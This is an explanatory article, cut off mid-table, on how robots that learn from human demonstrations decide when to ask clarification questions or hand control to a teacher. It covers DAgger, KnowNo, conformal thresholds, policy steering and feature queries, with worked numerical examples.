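# Clarification questions and transfer of control between human teachers and agents that learn from demonstrations

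## Why a learner needs to ask and to give up control

Learning from demonstration, also called imitation learning or programming by demonstration, trains a robot or a computer program by showing it how a person does a task. A teacher performs the task several times, and an algorithm derives the behaviour from the recordings. The teacher may push the robot's arm through the motion by hand, steer it from a distance with a joystick or a virtual-reality headset, or do the task in front of its cameras. In ordinary programming, an engineer specifies the robot's movements or goal positions and has to specify them again when the surroundings change. *Recent Advances in Robot Learning from Demonstration* (Ravichandar, Polydoros and colleagues, 2019) recommends learning from demonstration for tasks where people can show the ideal behaviour but can't easily script it or define it as a quantity to maximise.

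Training usually produces a policy, a rule that gives an action for each situation. The policy has to work in situations that no demonstration covered. Chernova and Thomaz (2014) point out in *Robot Learning from Human Teachers* that a teacher cannot show the correct behaviour for everything a robot might encounter, and that human patience is limited.

Suppose a teacher shows a robot arm ten times how to carry a full mug across a table with a laptop on it (an example adapted from Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), *Robots That Know What to Ask*). The mug always stays upright, but it sometimes passes close to the laptop and sometimes well clear of it. From these demonstrations, the arm can learn to move in roughly the right way, but not how the teacher wants it to move near the laptop or what to do once the mug has strayed from the teacher's usual path.

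### Copying the teacher, and how errors compound

The simplest way to use the ten carries is behaviour cloning, which splits each recording into short time steps and pairs the robot's observation at each step with the teacher's command. If each carry lasts 100 steps, ten carries yield 1,000 pairs. Supervised learning, the same technique that trains a program to label photographs, then adjusts a neural network until it assigns high probability to the teacher's command for each observation. The network represents a policy π, and training maximises the sum of log π(a | o) over all recorded pairs of observation o and action a.

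Supervised learning normally assumes that a model will be used on the same kind of cases it was trained on. A policy violates this assumption because its own actions determine what it observes next. Suppose the cloned policy gives a wrong command once in 1,000 steps while the mug is somewhere the teacher also took it. If a wrong command didn't affect later steps, a 100-step carry would average 0.1 wrong steps. But if a wrong command moves the mug to a place that isn't in the recordings, and the policy then gets every later step wrong, roughly one carry in ten goes off course and the average rises to 4.9 wrong steps. Doubling the carry to 200 steps raises the average to about 19, nearly four times as many. Without this effect, the average would only double.

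This is called compounding error. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that a policy that errs with probability ε in the situations the teacher visits can make as many as T²ε mistakes over T steps. For the 100-step carry, the bound is 10 mistakes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) attributes the factor of T² to the learner's inability to get back on track after one mistake.

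More demonstrations of the same kind may not help a learner. Ross and colleagues trained a program to steer a kart in a racing game, on a floating track that the kart can fall off. With plain cloning, extra laps from the human expert brought no improvement, because the laps were all much alike and none showed the expert recovering from a mistake. In a second experiment, on a Super Mario game, the expert was a planning algorithm that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned player often got stuck against obstacles, a position for which it had no example.

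### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed is DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the teacher's advice in the situations that the learner itself gets into:

1. The teacher demonstrates the task, and behaviour cloning produces a first policy.
2. The learner acts with that policy, mistakes included, while the system records every situation it reaches.
3. For each of those situations, the teacher supplies the action that they would have taken.
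4. The new pairs join all the earlier ones, and training starts again on the whole collection.
5. The cycle repeats, and at the end the designer keeps the policy that does best on a validation test.

An optional refinement is to have the teacher's actions control the system at randomly chosen steps in early rounds, when the learner would otherwise reach situations that a better policy would avoid.

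After 15 rounds of training, each adding one lap of new data, the policy never fell off the kart track. The Mario player learned to free itself from obstacles because it had been stuck against them in earlier rounds and had labels for that position.

The guarantee also changes. If the learner errs with probability ε in the situations it reaches itself, the extra cost is at most uTε, where u is the most that a single wrong action can add to the cost when the teacher acts from then on. If the teacher could always rescue a straying mug with three extra steps, the bound for the 100-step carry would be 0.3 instead of 10. The gain depends on u being small. If a wrong action can spill coffee on the keyboard, no later action repairs the damage, so u is as large as the task allows and the guarantee is no better than the one for cloning.

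Some theorists doubt that the teacher's extra labour is necessary. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) noticed that the familiar argument holds the error rate fixed as the task gets longer, although a longer demonstration also contains more to learn from. They proved that cloning with the logarithmic objective given above can match DAgger's dependence on task length if the teacher acts deterministically and a single network, used at every time step, can represent the teacher's behaviour. They also showed that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the teacher during learning can do better in general.

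A robot's commands, however, are continuous quantities such as speeds and angles, which a learner never reproduces exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) constructed worst-case tasks in which the error of a smooth, deterministic learned policy grows exponentially with the length of the task, even though disturbances in the underlying system die out by themselves. They also found that the error shrinks when the demonstrations are sufficiently spread out, or when the policy issues actions in chunks, several from each observation. Foster and colleagues tested a simulated walking body with continuous controls and found that the loss did not grow with task length.

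*Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost every large robot policy of recent years uses action chunks, and that they reduce compounding errors. Yet teams using such policies still have people correct them. *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training* (2026) describes small errors in approach and finger contact that carry a robot hand into situations its teachers had not shown, and adds operators' corrections to the training data for that reason. In *RoboPrompt* (2026), repeated rounds of correction on three real tasks, including hanging up a cup, raised the success rate while the amount of steering people had to supply fell or stayed about level. These results suggest that cloning alone is often not enough on physical robots, although in theory it could be.

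### Inferring what the teacher wants

Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers the teacher's purpose from the demonstrations. The learner assumes that the teacher was trying to maximise some reward function, a numerical description of what they want. It estimates that function from the demonstrations, then plans actions that score well on it. This is useful because a purpose can carry over to a new table where a copied movement would fail.

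Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and Ng and Russell made this a central issue in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). An extreme example, used in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, is a reward that equals zero everywhere. Every behaviour is optimal for it, so it fits any set of demonstrations. Even perfect information about optimal behaviour does not determine the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch start from this fact and show that, for one class of problems, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity. Ten demonstrations of carrying something past a laptop that never moves provide little of that variety.

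Merker and colleagues' model makes the gap in the mug example exact. They write the reward of a carry as a weighted sum of features: uprightness, distance to the laptop and so on, each feature φᵢ with a weight θᵢ that says how much the teacher cares about it. They add a second number per feature, βᵢ, for how consistently the teacher attended to it while demonstrating. The probability of a carry is then proportional to

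exp(β₁θ₁φ₁ + β₂θ₂φ₂ + …).

Attention (β) and importance (θ) enter the model only as a product. That product is zero if the teacher does not care about the laptop, and close to zero if the teacher cares a great deal but was busy keeping the coffee level, so the recordings look the same in both cases. Conventional methods treat the variation in the recordings as a sign of indifference, and the robot may learn to carry coffee a few centimetres from the keyboard. More demonstrations from the same distracted teacher would not correct this.

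### Questions, takeovers and handbacks

Asking a clarification question would help. This is a request for information about what the teacher wants, and the learner keeps control while making it. Merker and colleagues' robot says it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop, then requests more demonstrations with that in mind. In the method from *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), the person instead states preferences after an explanation directs their attention to the unclear features. Finding those features is a separate statistical problem.

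In another version of the example, the teacher has said that the mug must stay 20 centimetres from the laptop, and the learner's reward function encodes that rule correctly. But the arm wobbles when it stretches, and the mug drifts by more than the margin allows. Another answer from the teacher would not help, because the learner lacks the precision to follow the rule. It needs someone to steer the mug through that part of the movement and leave a record of how it was done.

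The original DAgger does not quite provide this, since the teacher labels situations without necessarily controlling the robot, and people are bad at labeling without control. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) observe in *HG-DAgger* that drivers rely on feeling the car respond, and that they give distorted labels when their steering has no effect or only works some of the time. In their driving simulations, DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner held control more of the time. They suspected that worsening labels were the cause, but this remained a hypothesis.

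Their own version gives the teacher uninterrupted control. On the test car, the human expert took control from the learner (a takeover) by turning the steering wheel, brought the car back to safety, and returned control to the learner (a handback) by pressing a button. Only the driving between the takeover and the handback supplies new training data. The arrangement is still used, for instance on the clothes-folding robot of *DeMaVLA* (2026), where an operator takes full control when a fold goes wrong and guides the robot back to a workable state.

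Systems differ in who decides when to transfer control. In a human-gated system, the teacher decides, which at the table means watching every carry and grabbing the controls when the mug gets too near the laptop. In a robot-gated system, the learner or a monitor attached to it decides, so the arm stops and requests help while the teacher may be doing something else. Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, argue that robot gating is preferable because constant watching is a heavy burden and becomes impractical when a few people supervise many robots. But if the monitor misses a failure, nobody is watching, so robot gating depends heavily on the rule that triggers the takeover.

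*BlenDAgger* (2026) still sorts existing methods into these two groups, and offers an alternative to full takeover that blends the person's commands with the policy's. Blending concerns whose commands move the arm at a given moment, whereas mixed initiative, also called shared initiative, concerns who may start a change. *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation* defines mixed initiative broadly as an interaction in which either party can take a turn at any time to steer what happens, as in most human conversation. *Mixed-Initiative variable autonomy for remotely operated mobile robots* (2019) adopts Jiang and Arkin's stricter definition for human-robot teams, in which initiative may concern anything from motor control to the goals of the mission, and is mixed only if each member has the authority to step in and seize it. A robot arm carrying a mug meets this definition if it can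 stop and call the teacher, the teacher can take control without being called, and the arm can resume on its own.

A complete episode at the table then runs through these steps:

1. The arm approaches the laptop and its doubt rises. The learner, or its monitor, has to establish whether the goal is unclear or the skill is missing.
2. If the goal is unclear, the learner chooses a question and the teacher answers it. The arm may wait, but it keeps control.
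3. If the skill is missing, or a spill is close, the teacher takes over, at the learner's request or on their own judgement.
4. The teacher steers the mug past the laptop. Someone, or some rule, decides that the arm can manage the rest, and the handback follows.
5. The answer and the recorded commands go into the training data, and the learner updates its policy or its estimate of the reward.
6. The next carry starts from the updated learner. Over many carries the designer has to keep the demands on the teacher within what a person can sustain, and has to test whether the requests come at the right moments. A low count of interventions is weak evidence by itself: as Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, warn, fewer interventions may cut costs, but withholding help that the robot needs can undermine safety or leave the task unfinished.

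## Telling an unclear goal from a missing skill

When the arm hesitates near the laptop, the teacher can either say how much room to leave or take over with a joystick. An answer takes a few seconds to give and may apply to every later carry. Steering requires the teacher's full attention until the mug is past the laptop.

The wrong kind of help wastes effort. Telling a wobbling robot arm the preferred distance doesn't steady it. An arm that moves well but hasn't learned the preferred distance may hand control to the teacher, who then steers it through a movement it could have made alone. The recording adds another example of a distance without showing why the teacher chose it.

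A policy's proposed actions can vary a lot even when it doesn't need help, so high variation alone is not a reliable reason to call for help. A policy may propose passing the laptop on either side because the teacher did both and doesn't mind which, because the teacher does mind but hasn't said so, or because the policy never learned the movement properly. Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, point out that a robot can grasp a cup in several good ways, so uncertainty about the action is a poor guide to whether the task will fail.

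Vision-language models, which take images as well as text and often serve as a robot's planner, often fail to recognize when an instruction is unclear or impossible. In *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026) paired photographs of robot workspaces with 6,069 instructions that a robot should not simply carry out. Some had an unclear goal, such as moving "the wooden block" when several blocks lie on the table, and others were clear but impossible, such as putting a keyboard inside a cup. The best model in the comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash, abstained from acting on 39.0% of the instructions. Gemini Robotics ER 1.6 Preview, a model built for planning robot actions, abstained on 16.5%, and better prompting raised that to 93.6%.

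The higher figure is less reassuring than it looks because every instruction in the set called for holding back, so a model that refused everything would score 100%. The benchmark also counts clarification questions and other admissions of uncertainty equally as successes, so it doesn't test whether a model can identify which kind of help it needs. Its missing-capability category covers absent equipment, such as a sense of smell, but the wobbling arm has the right equipment and uses it badly.

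### KnowNo and the conformal threshold

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) introduced KnowNo, an earlier method that deals only with unclear goals. It is for robots that follow instructions in ordinary language. A large language model plans the next step, and a separate controller carries it out. In the paper's main example, someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave when there is a plastic bowl and a metal bowl on the counter.

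In KnowNo, a language model writes four different next steps, labelled A to D, and the program adds option E, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives each letter becomes that option's score. Scoring whole sentences would work less well, because the probability of a sentence depends heavily on its length. KnowNo keeps every option whose score reaches a threshold. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, the robot shows them to a person, who picks one or, if the right option is missing, stops the robot.

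The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses past cases to decide how many options to keep. The designer collects N calibration cases for which the right option is known. For each case, the designer computes 1 minus the score that the model gave the right option, so a high number means that the model did badly. The designer then picks a tolerated error rate ε and sorts these numbers. The threshold, q̂, is the number in position

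k = (N + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up.

In a new case, the robot keeps every option with a score of at least 1 − q̂.

With 80 cases and a target of 85%, (80 + 1) × 0.85 = 68.85, which rounds up to 69, so q̂ is the 69th smallest of the 80 numbers. If a new case comes from the same source as those 80, its number is equally likely to take any of the 81 places in the combined order. It falls among the lowest 69 with probability 69/81, or 85.2%, and the right option is kept whenever it does.

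This argument doesn't require the model's probabilities to be accurate, but with a poor model the person has to answer more questions. When Ren and colleagues used GPT-3.5 as the planner, it favoured the letters D and E regardless of content. It still met the 85% target, but it needed help in 86% of cases, compared with 67% for the language model in their main experiments.

In the same experiments, a mobile robot using KnowNo in an office kitchen settled on a correct plan in 87% of trials, compared with 62% when it never asked questions. It completed the task in only 76% of trials, so in roughly one trial in nine it had a correct plan but failed to carry it out, which more questions would not have fixed. Ren and colleagues say the main limitation is that KnowNo's guarantee assumes the robot can execute whatever plan it chooses.

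### Choosing among the robot's own movements

Yuan and colleagues' method, uncertainty-aware policy steering, closes this gap by building the list of options from movements that the robot's policy actually produces. At each decision point, it works as follows:

1. The policy proposes ten movements from the current camera images. It is a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into a movement, so repeated runs give different proposals.
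2. A world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show after given commands, plays each proposal forward. The policy issues only short chunks of movement, whose results look much alike. The system therefore feeds the last predicted image back to the policy, gets the next chunk, and continues until it has imagined a whole phase, such as grasping or placing.
3. A vision-language model describes each imagined outcome in a sentence, for example that the robot inserts the block into the back right hole. Proposals with the same meaning become one option.
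4. The system adds the option "none of the above".
5. A second vision-language model, the verifier, scores how well each option fits the instruction.
6. The system keeps the options that pass a conformal threshold.

If a single movement remains, the robot carries it out until the next decision point. If several options remain, the robot asks which one the teacher wants, rewrites the instruction to include the answer, and scores the options again. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks the teacher to take over, and a small additional network learns from the teacher's corrections.

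KnowNo's option E means that the planner failed to list the right step, which a person can supply in words. It looks similar to "none of the above" in policy steering, but that answer means that none of the ten movements would do what the teacher asked.

### Scoring by possible intentions

Verifiers of this kind tend to be overconfident. Suppose a teacher says to put a block in the hole on "my dominant-hand side", and all ten proposals use the right-hand hole. A verifier that scores the options directly will strongly favor that hole because it is the only one listed, without accounting for the possibility that the teacher is left-handed.

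Yuan and colleagues therefore split the scoring into stages. The verifier lists the intentions θ that the teacher might have, estimates how probable each one is given the instruction L, and then scores the options separately under each intention. The final score of option y is

P(y | L) = Σ P(y | θ) × P(θ | L),

where the sum runs over the possible intentions, and the outcome descriptions are held fixed.

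In an example with invented numbers, the verifier assigns equal probability to the teacher being left- or right-handed. If the teacher is right-handed, the right-hand hole scores 0.95 and "none" scores 0.05. If the teacher is left-handed, the scores swap. Averaging gives each option 0.50. Both exceed the threshold of 0.35, so the robot asks which hand the teacher uses. If the teacher replies "left", only "none" remains in the next round, and the robot requests a takeover. The robot therefore asks one question to clarify the instruction before it finds that it also lacks the skill.

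### From scores to a decision

Calibration differs from the simple case because an ambiguous instruction has more than one correct option and a task has several decision points. For each calibration case, the system finds the lowest score that the verifier gave to any correct option at any decision point and subtracts it from 1. The threshold based on these numbers is meant to keep all the correct options throughout the task.

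When several options are correct, KnowNo uses the highest-scoring one, which guarantees only that at least one acceptable option is kept. This suits a person who wants a soda and would be happy with either brand on the table. Yuan and colleagues instead want the robot to present every plausible reading so that it doesn't guess at an unstated wish. The robot then asks a needless question whenever the teacher has no preference.

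The table applies the rule to the mug, using invented scores and q̂ = 0.65. With this q̂, an option needs a score of at least 0.35. The ten proposals lead to three outcomes: the mug ends up left of the laptop, ends up right of it, or tips over.

| Instruction | Left | Right | Tips over | None of the above | Options kept | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Put it to the left of the laptop" | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.08 | left | act |
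| "Put it next to the laptop" | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.12 | left, right | ask |
| "Put it behind the laptop" | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.87 | none of the above | request a takeover |

The actual threshold would probably be close to this one. In Yuan and colleagues' calibration data, half of the 80 instructions were ambiguous, and nearly all of these produced numbers between 0.5 and 0.7. Their numbers could not be below 0.5, since two correct options cannot both score above one half. Nearly all the clear instructions produced numbers below 0.5. The 69th smallest number therefore comes from an ambiguous instruction, so an option needs a score between 0.3 and 0.5 to meet the threshold.

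The mix of calibration cases therefore affects whether the robot asks questions. Suppose a set has 72 clear instructions, all with numbers below 0.5, and only 8 ambiguous ones. The 69th smallest number now belongs to a clear case, so an option needs a score above 0.5 to pass. Two options can't both pass, so the robot never asks a question. For "put it next to the laptop" it would keep no options, a result that the three rules above don't cover. The threshold would still keep the correct options in 69 of the 80 cases, or 86%, just above the target. A designer who wants reliable questions has to check this rate separately for ambiguous instructions.

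### Experiments

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on a real robot arm with two tasks: putting a cup into one of two bins, marked "clean" and "dirty", and inserting a table leg into the left or right hole of a tabletop. They also tested it in simulation on a third task, placing a square nut on a peg with its handle facing left or right. The policies learned from 100 demonstrations for each real task and 120 for the simulated one, covering both variants of each task. Each test used 20 clear instructions and 20 ambiguous ones, such as "move the cup to a bin".

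In the reported tests, intention-based scoring with the conformal threshold kept the correct options at least 85% of the time and asked fewer needless questions than the alternatives. When the verifier reasoned step by step before scoring, it often classified nearly every instruction as ambiguous and asked about it. There is little evidence on missing skills. Among the 20 clear instructions tested on the real robot, there was one case where no proposal grasped the object and five where none placed it correctly.

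Each figure in the next table is the percentage of 20 trials in which the robot's chosen movement achieved what the teacher wanted. Of the two comparison methods, HG-DAgger lets the watching teacher decide when to take over, and EnsembleDAgger requests a takeover when several copies of the policy disagree.

| Method | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Table leg, clear | Table leg, ambiguous | Nut, clear | Nut, ambiguous |
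|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 35 | 35 | 30 | 30 | 45 | 25 |
| EnsembleDAgger, after learning from takeovers | 40 | 50 | 30 | 35 | 45 | 30 |
| HG-DAgger, after learning from takeovers | 50 | 55 | 30 | 40 | 60 | 45 |
| Verifier without calibration or questions | 80 | 50 | 65 | 40 | 65 | 25 |
| Policy steering with questions | 85 | 65 | 70 | 55 | 60 | 55 |
| The same, after learning from takeovers | 90 | 80 | 75 | 70 | 70 | 65 |

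Questions helped where they should. Compared with the uncalibrated verifier, success on ambiguous instructions rose by 15 percentage points in both real tasks and by 30 in the simulation, while success on clear instructions barely moved. Fifteen points is only three trials out of 20, but all three tasks point the same way. (The size of the simulated gain is uncertain: the published chart puts the uncalibrated verifier at 25% on ambiguous instructions, and the appendix puts it at zero.)

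Success rates count a justified request for help as a failure, just like a wrong movement. For the ambiguous cup instructions, Yuan and colleagues also break the results down by type of error. With an uncalibrated verifier, the robot carried out a wrong movement in 8 of 20 trials. With calibration and questions, it did so in 2, succeeded in 13 and rightly requested help in the other 5. After learning from takeovers, it succeeded in 16, but carried out a wrong movement in the other 4 and never requested help. Two extra errors could easily be chance, but there was no sign that the more skilled robot had become better at noticing its remaining failures, even though the procedure includes recalibration after training.

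The comparison with HG-DAgger and EnsembleDAgger is less informative than it looks, because neither the original policy nor the network that learns the corrections takes the instruction as an input. Without a verifier to choose among proposals, the robot can't tell which bin the teacher named, so with two equally likely bins it would be right about half the time even if its movements were flawless. HG-DAgger's 50% and 55% on the cup task are about what that alone would produce, so they can't show whether policy steering collects more useful corrections.

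### Counting the teacher's effort

Policy steering also needed less intervention. Yuan and colleagues measured the share of steps in each trial that involved human intervention, then averaged it across trials. On the cup task, the rate was 0.06 for policy steering, 0.10 for HG-DAgger and 0.16 for EnsembleDAgger. In the same order, the rates were 0.05, 0.06 and 0.26 on the table leg, and 0.058, 0.20 and 0.27 in the simulation.

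Part of policy steering's advantage over HG-DAgger is expected. Under HG-DAgger, the teacher takes over whenever the arm departs from what they want, even if it is moving competently toward the wrong bin. Policy steering can pick another proposal or ask the teacher what they want, and request a takeover only when no proposal works.

But the measure counts a question as a single step of intervention, on the grounds that answering is easier than steering. A step lasts a fraction of a second, which is too short for a person to read a question, think and reply. If a trial lasts 100 steps and half the trials include one question, counting each question as ten steps would raise the rate on the cup task from 0.06 to 0.105, slightly above HG-DAgger's. Under the same assumptions, three steps per question would be enough to erase the difference on the table leg, and almost 30 would be needed in the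 simulation.

The measure also favours HG-DAgger in one respect, because it ignores the time the teacher spends watching without intervening. The large gap to EnsembleDAgger on the real tasks doesn't depend much on how one counts questions. The small gap to HG-DAgger depends on how much an interruption burdens the teacher compared with constant watching, which the experiments didn't measure.

### When new cases differ from the calibration cases

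The conformal guarantee holds only if new cases and calibration cases are random draws from the same source. The design of the cup experiment almost ensured this, because the test instructions came from the same list of sentences as the calibration set and only the sampled movements were new. In the simulation, the test sentences were new but came from the same pool. Neither experiment shows what happens when a different teacher phrases instructions differently, or when someone adds a third bin.

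The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. The formula that Ren and colleagues give for a fixed set implies that with 80 cases, the true rate varies around 85% with a standard deviation of about four percentage points. With the 400 cases they used, the standard deviation is less than two points. A designer who needs 85% from one particular robot should collect more than 80 cases or set a target above 85%.

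Derner (2026), in *CATWAY*, objects to the guarantee itself as well as to its fragility. The guarantee concerns which options end up in the set, but an operator cares about the consequences of the resulting action. A target of 85% is the same whether a mistake puts a cup in the wrong bin or spills coffee on a keyboard. Derner's alternative starts from explicit costs. Suppose acting on an ambiguous instruction costs 5 and asking about a clear one costs 1. If p is the probability that the instruction is clear, acting costs 5(1 − p) on average and asking costs p, so the robot should act only when p exceeds 5/6. Suppose instead that the danger is an unsafe instruction, which costs 20 to carry out and 2 to ask about, while asking about a safe one still costs 1. The robot should then act only when the probability that the instruction is safe exceeds 18/19.

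Derner fitted his method to household instructions and then applied it unchanged to two new robot domains. It had significantly lower costs than the simpler alternatives in all 18 household comparisons but in only 9 of 18 comparisons in the new domains, where it was never significantly worse. So explicit costs don't remove the problem of unfamiliar cases either. His tests also covered only decisions about text. An instruction beyond the robot's abilities leads to a refusal, but the method can't detect when a robot can attempt a movement but will probably fail.

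### Whether the descriptions are faithful

Policy steering can detect a missing skill if the world model predicts the botched movement and the description mentions it. Yuan and colleagues assume both. During calibration, people mark which descriptions fit the instruction, so the threshold reflects how well the verifier matches descriptions to instructions. The threshold doesn't protect against descriptions of events that won't happen.

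The assumption that the world model predicts outcomes accurately is weakest in the tasks that need the most skill. The world model for each real task learned from 350 recorded attempts, and Yuan and colleagues attribute the lower success on the table leg and the nut to its difficulty with precise contact. Existing benchmarks offer little help in checking such predictions. Of the 64 benchmarks for agents that operate computers or robots that Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) reviewed in *Multimodal Embodied Agents*, only 5 explicitly assess whether an agent can predict the effects of its actions, and only 3 assess whether it can judge the outcome afterwards. If the world model fails to predict the wobble in the mug arm, the verifier reads that the mug arrives safely, one option remains, and the arm goes ahead without requesting a takeover.

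## Finding what a few demonstrations leave open and asking about it

KnowNo and policy steering look for several readings of an instruction, but demonstrations have no wording to examine. The teacher carried the mug ten times without mentioning the laptop, so the learner has to discover that the recordings leave open how to treat the laptop before the robot arm can ask about it.

More recordings of the same kind can't separate attention from importance, because in the model from Merker and colleagues they reveal only the product of the two. A teacher with attention 0.1 and importance 5 is just as likely to produce any given set of carries as a teacher with attention 5 and importance 0.1.

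A question can draw the teacher's attention to a feature without changing how much the teacher cares about it. If the teacher starts keeping the mug away from the laptop after the robot asks about the distance, the earlier variation probably came from inattention. If nothing changes, the teacher probably doesn't care about the distance.

### Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying

Merker, Walker and Bobu built this idea into a method called Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying, or ASQ, which they published in May 2026. It works as follows:

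1. The designer supplies a list of candidate features. A language model removes those that a typical person wouldn't consider necessary for the task.
2. The program measures each remaining feature in every demonstration and computes its variance. A feature that the teacher controlled carefully should vary little.
3. It compares each variance with two reference distributions, one for teachers who attend to the feature and one for teachers who don't.
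4. It scores every possible set of unclear features and picks the most probable set.
5. The robot tells the teacher which features those are.
6. The teacher gives a few more demonstrations with that in mind.
7. The program infers the reward function from the old and new demonstrations together, with different assumptions about attention for each group.

A raw variance means little without the reference distributions because distance to a laptop, for example, naturally varies more than height above a table. To build the distributions, Merker and colleagues simulated teachers for every combination of features a teacher could attend to, repeatedly drew ten demonstrations from each teacher, and recorded how much each feature varied.

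Suppose the variance in laptop distance is six times as probable for an inattentive teacher as for an attentive one (all numbers here are invented). The variance in height is half as probable for the inattentive teacher, and the variance in tilt is one-twentieth as probable. The method treats the features as independent, so it multiplies these ratios. The set containing only laptop distance scores 6. Adding height lowers the score to 3, and adding tilt instead lowers it to 0.3. If all sets were equally likely beforehand, the robot asks only about the laptop.

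In step 7, the program assumes low attention to the laptop and high attention to everything else during the original ten carries, and the reverse during the new ones. The weight for the laptop therefore comes mainly from the new carries, and the other weights come mainly from the original ten.

The variance test can fail when the demonstrations are too similar. If every carry started and ended at the same two points, with the laptop always in the far corner, the distance would hardly vary, even if the teacher never thought about it. Merker and colleagues mention poor coverage of this kind as a cause of unclear features, but their test would probably misclassify it as careful teaching.

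### How well the diagnosis and the request work

In simulation, a robot arm carried a coffee cup across a table with a laptop on it and a person beside it. Four features mattered: distance to the laptop, distance to the person, height and tilt. A simulated teacher gave ten demonstrations that neglected one or two of these features, then up to five more on request. To score a learned reward function, Merker and colleagues took the 20 test trajectories it ranked highest and evaluated them with the true reward function.

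ASQ generally raised this score faster than requests about random features, and came close to a version that knew the neglected features in advance. When the teacher neglected height, there was little to gain, because carries that did well on the other three features tended to do well on height too. ASQ also did at least as well as random requests after the designers added four irrelevant objects, such as a fork. These conditions favour ASQ, because the simulated teachers either attended to a feature steadily or ignored it, as the method assumes.

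Twelve people then taught a real robot arm by moving it by hand. They knew all four objectives beforehand, so nobody had a reason to be indifferent to the laptop. In one condition the robot only requested demonstrations, in another it first showed its own attempt, and in a third it named the feature it was unsure about. It always named the right feature, so the study tested the effect of the request, not whether the robot could identify that feature itself. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only requested demonstrations and by 0.016 when it first showed its own attempt.

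The improvement is small, and it depends on how the program processed the demonstrations. After the robot named a feature, the program could apply the weights from step 7, on the assumption that the teacher was attending to that feature. Without those weights, the score after an explanation fell by 0.017, about as much as in the other conditions. When the program applied the weights in every condition, the remaining differences could have been due to chance. The study therefore gives little evidence that people demonstrated the unclear feature much better after hearing its name. The clearer benefit was in identifying which feature their demonstrations were about. When the robot instead showed its own attempt, participants often picked the wrong feature to correct.

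Participants also interpreted the robot's wording differently. When it expressed uncertainty about distance to the laptop, some moved the mug as far away as they could, while others showed how to work safely close to the laptop. The standard deviation of laptop distance across participants was 0.137, compared with 0.062 after the bare request. Merker and colleagues suggest asking whether a feature matters before requesting demonstrations of it, and showing pictures of the intended behaviour.

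### Four ways to ask

*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compares three kinds of query. The robot can ask whether a feature matters (a feature query), ask whether a movement was correct (a label query), or request a new example from a chosen starting point (a demonstration query). Later work on reward learning relies heavily on preference queries, in which the teacher chooses between two movements. The times in the table are averages from the 2012 paper's robot experiment, which didn't include preference queries.

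| Query | Version for the mug | Seconds to ask | Seconds to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | The arm carries the mug past the laptop and asks whether that was right | 14.1 | 3.3 |
| Demonstration | The arm holds the mug at an unusual starting point and asks the teacher to show the rest | 7.4 | 24.1 |
| Feature | The arm asks whether distance to the laptop matters | 9.6 | 7.2 |
| Preference | The arm shows two carries and asks which is better | – | – |

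A demonstration query took about 31 seconds in total, and the other two kinds took about 17 seconds each. Some people didn't understand the feature queries until the experimenter repeated them. Excluding those cases, the average answer took 4.1 seconds.

The 18 participants in this experiment taught a humanoid robot to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour soda. Thirteen considered the feature queries the smartest. Ten found the label queries easiest to answer, though the differences in ease could have been due to chance. The researchers scripted the questions and paired each skill with one type of query, so some of these judgments may reflect the skill or the particular question rather than the type of query.

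People strongly favour feature queries when they are the learners. In a separate experiment, 12 participants watched videos of unfamiliar tasks and asked an average of 41 questions each. About 82% of the questions were about features, 14% asked whether an action was right, and 4% requested a demonstration. Participants often pointed at an object or moved it as they spoke. A robot can do the same instead of describing joint angles in words. The soda robot held the bottle at different heights while asking whether it could pour from them.

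The quick answers have drawbacks. A "no" to a label query doesn't identify which part of the movement was wrong, and asking the query may require the robot to spill some cereal. A "yes" can also mislead. One participant approved a way of pouring and later explained that it would work only with a full box. Another said that the answer to a feature query "depended".

A teacher who says that the mug's distance from the laptop matters still hasn't said how much it matters compared with keeping the mug level. The agent can find out with a preference query that makes the teacher choose between keeping the mug farther away and keeping it more level.

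### Choosing between possible questions

A robot can generate thousands of pairs of carries, so it needs a way to pick a useful one. The usual model of the teacher's answer says that carry A is more likely to win the more its reward R exceeds that of carry B:

P(A) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

The learner can use this to compute a question's expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce its uncertainty about the reward weights w. If q is the answer, then

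gain = H(w) − the average of H(w | q) over the possible answers.

H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. It equals 1 when two possibilities are equally likely and 0 when the learner is certain.

Suppose the learner has correctly inferred that the teacher gives a level mug a weight of 5, but assigns equal probability to weights of 3 and 0 for staying far from the laptop. A carry scores 1 on the first feature if the mug is level and 0 if it is tilted, and 1 on the second if the mug stays far from the laptop and 0 if it goes near. The table uses these invented numbers to compare two questions.

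| | Near and level, or far and level? | Near and level, or far and tilted? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of choosing "near" if the laptop weight is 3 | 5% | 88% |
| Chance of choosing "near" if the laptop weight is 0 | 50% | 99% |
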